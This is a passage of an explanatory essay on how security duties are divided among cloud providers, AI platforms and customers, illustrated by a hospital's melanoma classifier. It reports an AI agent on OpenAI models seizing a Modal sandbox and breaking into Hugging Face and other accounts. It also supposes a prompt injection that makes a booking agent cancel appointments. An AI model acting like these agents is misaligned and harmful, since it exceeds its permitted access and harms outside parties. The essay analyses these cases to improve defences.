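Few organisations use only one type of cloud service. The hospital might keep photographs in a storage service, run the classifier on a rented machine and send patients' questions to a language model API. Google Cloud lists such combinations as a difficulty of shared responsibility, because the customer has to work out where different services' controls overlap or leave gaps.

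The general models also leave out deadlines, which providers set in their own terms. Modal, a New York company that runs customers' code and models, gives itself 24 hours to address a critical flaw once a patch or other remedy is public, a week for a serious one and a month for a medium one. These targets are strict, but the first reported attack on the inference server LMDeploy came 12.5 hours after the advisory. Modal's customers are responsible for backing up their own data. Under the *Shared responsibility model* of Denvr, a GPU cloud, customers are also responsible for open internet ports and any encryption on their side.

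### Adding the model to the division

Language models gave cloud providers new security responsibilities to divide with their customers. Microsoft splits an AI service into three layers. The platform runs the model and holds its weights, the application turns a user's request into a prompt and may add documents or tools, and usage is what people do with the result. Whoever does the work in a layer normally secures it. A customer of Microsoft's finished Copilot products is therefore mainly responsible for accounts, data and staff training, while a company that builds its own application on Azure OpenAI must also secure that application.

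Microsoft advises companies to start with finished products, because these leave the customer with the least to secure. This advice makes sense for a small hospital with no security team, and it also favours Microsoft's most complete products.

Manral (2023) proposed a similar division of responsibility in *Generative AI*, published on the site of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. On a managed platform, the provider is responsible for the model and its training data. On rented infrastructure, the customer chooses the model and has to check where it and any further training data came from.

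AWS sorts uses by how much of the model the customer owns. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* has five scopes:

1. Staff use a public chatbot.
2. The organisation buys a business application with AI features.
3. It builds its own application on another company's model.
4. It trains another company's model further on its own data.
5. It trains a model from scratch.

The melanoma classifier belongs in scope 4, because the hospital continued training a public network. According to AWS, the hospital should treat the finished model as being as sensitive as the most sensitive data that went into it. If a patient demands the deletion of their photographs, AWS says the only fully effective way to remove them from the model is to train a new version without them. In scopes 3 and 4, AWS also tells customers to check the legal terms of both the service and the company that made the model.

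Google introduced its Secure AI Framework in 2023 and later added a map of risks that assigns each one to the model's creator, its consumer or both. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix divides duties more finely, among cloud providers, model providers, application providers and "orchestrated service providers", which are companies whose platforms connect models to a business's systems. OpenRouter, the relay whose shared accounts undid the separation between customers' caches, would fit this last category, but it has no obvious place in a division between one provider and one customer. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) described a revised version in July 2026, and the Alliance now publishes separate instructions for different roles.

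### Software that acts by itself

The newest versions concern agents, models that can use tools and carry out tasks. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* ranks agents by how much they may do without a person. At the hospital, an agent in the first scope could look up free appointments for a patient with a suspicious mole. In the second, it would propose one and wait for a receptionist to approve it. In the third, it would book the appointment when asked, and in the fourth, it would respond to the test result by booking one without being asked.

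AWS names six areas to control for an AI agent, including its identity, its stored memory and a record of its actions. One requirement is that an agent must not let people do more than their own permissions allow. Google's Vertex AI training jobs, though not agents, did let people exceed their permissions.

But AWS's matrix does not divide the six areas between provider and customer. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposed a version with several dimensions instead of a single scale of autonomy. Individual products have clearer terms. AWS takes responsibility for the models and testing agents in its Security Agent product. Replit, a platform on which an AI agent builds applications, secures the agent and the platform, while customers are responsible for what their application contains and how they set up Replit's tools.

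These terms work when one company supplies the whole agent. If the hospital builds a booking agent from one company's model, a second company's platform and a third company's calendar tool, a hidden instruction in a patient's message might make the agent cancel every appointment for the week. Each supplier could then argue that another supplier's part was at fault.

### Duties for one classifier in four deployments

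The matrix below shows who is responsible for seven duties in four deployments of the melanoma classifier. In the first, the hospital rents a virtual machine with a GPU. In the second, it uploads its model to a managed platform. In the third, it sends photographs to another company's classifier through an API. In the fourth, it puts its own classifier in a phone app.

"Disputed" marks cells where the published divisions of responsibility differ, and "gap" marks cells where those from AWS, Microsoft, Google and Manral do not clearly assign responsibility. In both cases, the cell names the party best placed to act.

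| Duty | Rented GPU | Managed platform | Model API | Phone app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | GPU provider for the host; hospital for everything in the virtual machine | Platform; hospital for code it uploads | API provider | Hospital for the app; Apple or Google for the phone's system (gap) |
| Tenant isolation | GPU provider (disputed) | Platform | API provider | Apple or Google, by keeping apps apart (gap) |
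| Model origin | Hospital | Hospital | API provider (disputed) | Hospital |
| Permissions | Hospital | Platform for defaults; hospital for its own choices (disputed) | Hospital | Hospital for what the app requests; patient for what to allow (gap) |
| Input data | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital for what it sends; API provider for screening attacks (disputed) | Hospital (gap) |
| Key storage | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital, on its backend and not in the app |
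| Incident notice | GPU provider to hospital; hospital to patients (gap) | Platform to hospital; hospital to patients (gap) | API provider to hospital; hospital to patients (gap) | Hospital to patients (gap) |

The dispute over isolation on a rented GPU is the easiest to settle. Manral makes the customer responsible for both the physical and the virtual infrastructure. AWS and Microsoft secure the physical infrastructure themselves, and AWS also secures the virtualisation software. The hospital cannot access either, so AWS's division of responsibility is the workable one. Cisco's *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief* adds that a customer with direct access to the hardware must also secure the GPU drivers and the model weights.

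Responsibility for permissions on a managed platform is harder to assign. Google describes access management as something it shares with the customer, while Microsoft lists it among the duties that customers always keep. Under both descriptions, the customer is responsible when a hospital administrator gives a colleague too much access. The descriptions differ on who is responsible when the platform creates an account with too much access by default.

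Sources disagree about who is responsible for the model's origin. Manral's division of responsibility includes only one AI provider, while AWS and the Cloud Security Alliance allow for a separate company that made the model. The hospital has a contract with the API provider but may have none with the model's maker, so it should go to the API provider first.

Microsoft builds filters for hostile inputs into its platform but also holds customers accountable for reducing the risk of prompt injection. Manral assigns much of the filtering to customers even in finished services, where they have the least control. The equivalent problem for the classifier is a photograph altered to hide a melanoma. Only the API provider can retrain the model to resist such images, and only the hospital can check who uploaded them.

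The right-hand column has the most gaps because the cloud responsibility models describe a provider and a business customer. Microsoft makes customers responsible for the phones their staff use, but the hospital's patients own their phones, and the hospital cannot make them install an update. It can block old versions of the app from its server, if the app uses one.

Responsibility for handling incidents, in the bottom row, is unclear in every deployment. Google admits that these responsibilities "aren't easily defined", because the customer often needs the provider's help to investigate. If somebody copies the classifier's weights from a managed platform, the provider may have the only logs of it.

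### Modal's open door

A dispute in July 2026 tested the division of responsibility between a platform and its customer. An AI agent running on OpenAI's models took over a sandbox on Modal's machines, then used it as a base for breaking into Hugging Face.

According to Modal, a customer had designed an application to compile and run code from anyone on the internet and had deployed it at a public address without a login. The agent's code stayed inside this customer's container and did not affect other customers' work. Modal lets customers open a sandbox to the public but says this is "never the default". Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Axios that the vulnerability was in the customer's code (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026).

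Modal has an obvious interest in this account, but it has some support. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which had investigated the intrusion, changed its timeline to state that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), OpenAI said that the agent had broken into four accounts at four services, and that the company had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion.

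Under the usual division of responsibility, Modal did its part because its isolation held, and the customer did not do theirs. But most of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had chosen neither party's settings. Dividing responsibility between a provider and its customer does not account for outsiders whom the customer's mistake puts at risk.

Modal recommends that customers limit a sandbox's outgoing connections to those it needs. Following that advice would have made this sandbox much less useful for attacking somebody else. Modal might have reduced that risk itself by blocking outgoing connections by default, but programs that download their own libraries would then stop working until the customer listed the permitted addresses.

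### Prevention, visibility and loss

The table compares the Modal case with three earlier ones that raise the same problem. Anyscale released Ray without a login, Google gave Vertex AI's training jobs broad default permissions, and a GPU provider misconfigured vCluster. Researchers found the Vertex AI and vCluster problems, so those rows list the losses an attack would have caused.

| Case | Who could have prevented it | Who could have seen it | Who bore the loss |
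|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Anyscale, with a login; operators, with a private network | Operators, and anyone scanning the internet | Operators |
| Vertex AI | Google | Google, and customers who inspected an account they had not created | Google's customers |
| vCluster | The GPU provider | The GPU provider, and its customers in part | Its customers and their users |
| Modal | Modal's customer | The customer, and perhaps Modal from unusual traffic | The customer and Hugging Face |

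Under AWS's rule, securing Ray was entirely the customer's job because the customer installed it. The cloud provider did nothing wrong, and the rule gives Anyscale no responsibility because it was neither the provider nor the customer. This is a serious omission for machine learning, which relies heavily on free software from third parties. If Anyscale had built a login into Ray, it would have protected thousands of clusters at once, whereas relying on private networks required every operator to get the settings right.

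Microsoft's rule that customers are always responsible for managing access works poorly for Vertex AI. Under that rule, the hospital would be at fault for permissions Google chose on an account Google created. A careful administrator could have looked up the permissions, but would have needed a reason to do so. Google was able to fix the problem for every customer, which is a good sign that the duty was Google's.

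In the vCluster case, almost every published division of responsibility correctly makes the GPU provider responsible for isolating customers. This did not help the customers much, because they depended on a provider that took months to act on the warnings from Nanos and colleagues.

vCluster replies that it cannot control how operators use its open-source software. It explains that it designed the product in 2021 for large companies' internal use, and that many GPU providers still believe that giving each customer separate control software is enough. That is a fair account of how the mistake happened, but it also means that vCluster knew about a common misunderstanding. A warning during installation would reach more operators than a page of documentation.

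### Unsafe defaults and what only the customer knows

Critics say shared responsibility lets providers blame customers for settings the providers chose. Google, a cloud provider, accepts much of this criticism, writing that most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration and that shared responsibility "stops short" of helping customers achieve better security. When thousands of customers make the same mistake, the product's design is a more likely cause than thousands of separate lapses, but a provider that can blame the customer for each breach has little reason to change that design.

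The usual reply is that only customers know what their data is and what they use it for. A provider that sees 10,000 photographs of moles cannot tell whether they come from a public archive or from patients' records, and it may have promised not to look. It also cannot tell whether an address without a login is a mistake or a deliberate public demonstration. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, adds that the customer decides what data to put into a service and "can't outsource accountability" for it.

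ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, compares the user of an AI platform to a driver, who must obey traffic laws whoever built the car. The comparison also supports the critics, because people do not blame drivers for manufacturing defects such as missing brakes.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. The provider knows what its product does by default, and the customer knows why it changed a setting. It would therefore be reasonable to hold providers and software makers responsible for the defaults, and customers responsible for changing them. Google would be responsible for Vertex AI's default permissions, and Modal's customer for the open sandbox. Anyscale would be responsible for releasing Ray without a login, although an operator who exposed it to the internet against the documentation's advice would share the blame.

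If the safe setting is too inconvenient, customers will turn it off, as some did with Kubeflow's private dashboard, and under this rule the provider could still blame them. A provider therefore also needs to offer a safe way to do what most customers want, such as a public address with a login page.

Google's alternative is "shared fate", in which the provider keeps helping customers to secure what they build. *It’s time for ‘shared responsibility’ to evolve. Here’s why*, an article promoting the idea, argues that the older division suited the early days of cloud computing but no longer describes the partnership that security requires. Google offers templates with its recommended security settings turned on, guides to a new customer's first decisions, and tools that check for risky settings. It has also arranged for the insurers Munich Re and Allianz to use measurements of a customer's security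 when quoting for cyber insurance.

Google's shared fate model includes templates with safe settings, which change what happens when a customer does nothing. Intruder, which sells security scanning, is therefore too harsh in dismissing the model as "just an assertion" that Google takes security seriously. The name suggests that Google would suffer alongside its customers, but Google's description doesn't promise to pay any of their losses. Customers have to buy the insurance from the insurers.

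In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partner agencies in several other countries, including the UK, made a stronger proposal in guidance called Secure by Design. They asked software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to ship products with the important protections turned on at no extra charge. Many products come with a "hardening guide" that lists the settings a customer should tighten. The agencies would prefer a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of turning off each protection.

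### Laws that bind providers and hospitals

Secure defaults are becoming a legal duty in the European Union. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device. Since September 11, 2026, their manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers will also have to sell products with secure default settings and repair vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period.

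The Cyber Resilience Act has large exceptions. It does not cover free software that nobody supplies commercially, so its effect on a project like Ray depends on how a company makes money from it. Services that run only in the cloud mostly fall under a separate law, the NIS2 directive, which also covers many hospitals. Medical devices are exempt and have their own regulation. The Act could therefore apply to a commercial gateway that the hospital buys, but not to a mole-checking app that counts as a medical device.

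The EU AI Act is more important for the classifier itself. Zhou and colleagues summarise Article 15 as requiring high-risk systems to resist poisoned training data, tampered models, doctored inputs and attacks on confidentiality. A melanoma classifier sold as a medical device will normally be high-risk, because an outside body has to assess it before it goes on sale. But Article 15 does not bind its supplier yet. Under the 2024 text, it applies to such products from August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest.

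The 2024 text set an earlier date, August 2, 2026, for the uses that the Act lists separately, such as software for choosing job applicants. The Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. Suppliers in these fields should check the current text of the Act.

Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks and protect them adequately from intruders. A hospital that uses such a model through an API does not take on these duties, but it cannot assume that they cover its own application, accounts or keys.

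Data protection law fills part of the gap in incident notification. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a hospital that discovers a breach of patients' data normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and a cloud provider processing the data for the hospital must tell the hospital without undue delay. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, also places duties on both. But these laws protect personal information, so they may not require the provider to tell the hospital about an intruder who steals only the classifier's weights or runs up a $100,000 bill.

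### Guidance that only advises

The main US and UK guidance on deploying AI is voluntary. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It is for organisations that run a system someone else developed, as the hospital would if it bought a classifier. It advises them to ask the developer for a threat model, a list of the attacks the developer expects. It also recommends inspecting an imported model in a separate environment before moving it to the main network. This inspection would help against a malicious pickle file, provided the separate environment contains no useful passwords.

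The UK government's January 2025 Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI assigns its provisions to roles, including developers, system operators and the people who control the data. The code is voluntary, although some provisions use the word "shall", as a law would. NIST's risk management framework and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix are also voluntary.

A contract can make voluntary guidance binding. A hospital, for example, can require a supplier to follow the UK code or the Alliance's matrix as a condition of purchase. This works best when the contract names the supplier's role, because a company that agrees only to follow "the matrix" could claim that an awkward control is the model provider's responsibility.

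### No duty to prove which model answered

None of the seven groups of frameworks that Zhou and colleagues compared covers service integrity from the customer's side. The groups include the EU AI Act, China's rules for generative AI, NIST's framework and the Cloud Security Alliance's threat guidance. Several deal with malicious models in the supply chain, but none requires a provider to let customers verify which model processed a request or how many tokens they should pay for. Article 50 of the AI Act requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content, but these show only that a machine produced the content, not whether it was the model the customer paid for.

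That comparison did not include the Cyber Resilience Act or the US and UK guidance. Under them, suppliers or operators should protect software and models from tampering, but they do not give the customer of a model API a way to check its answers or its bill either.

A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model may still be breaking its contract, and perhaps laws against deception. But the hospital would have to prove it, and the provider holds most of the evidence. The contract can therefore name the exact model version and require notice before any change. It can give the hospital the right to test the service, publish the results and see a record of the tokens behind each bill. It can also require attestation where the hardware supports it.

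The contract should also set a deadline, in hours, for the provider to report a breach, whether it involves stolen weights, keys or patients' data. The largest providers may refuse to negotiate with a single hospital, but a group of hospitals buying together would be harder to turn away. The contract should specify the model's numerical precision as well as its name. Otherwise, the provider could serve a heavily rounded copy and argue that it had delivered the promised model.
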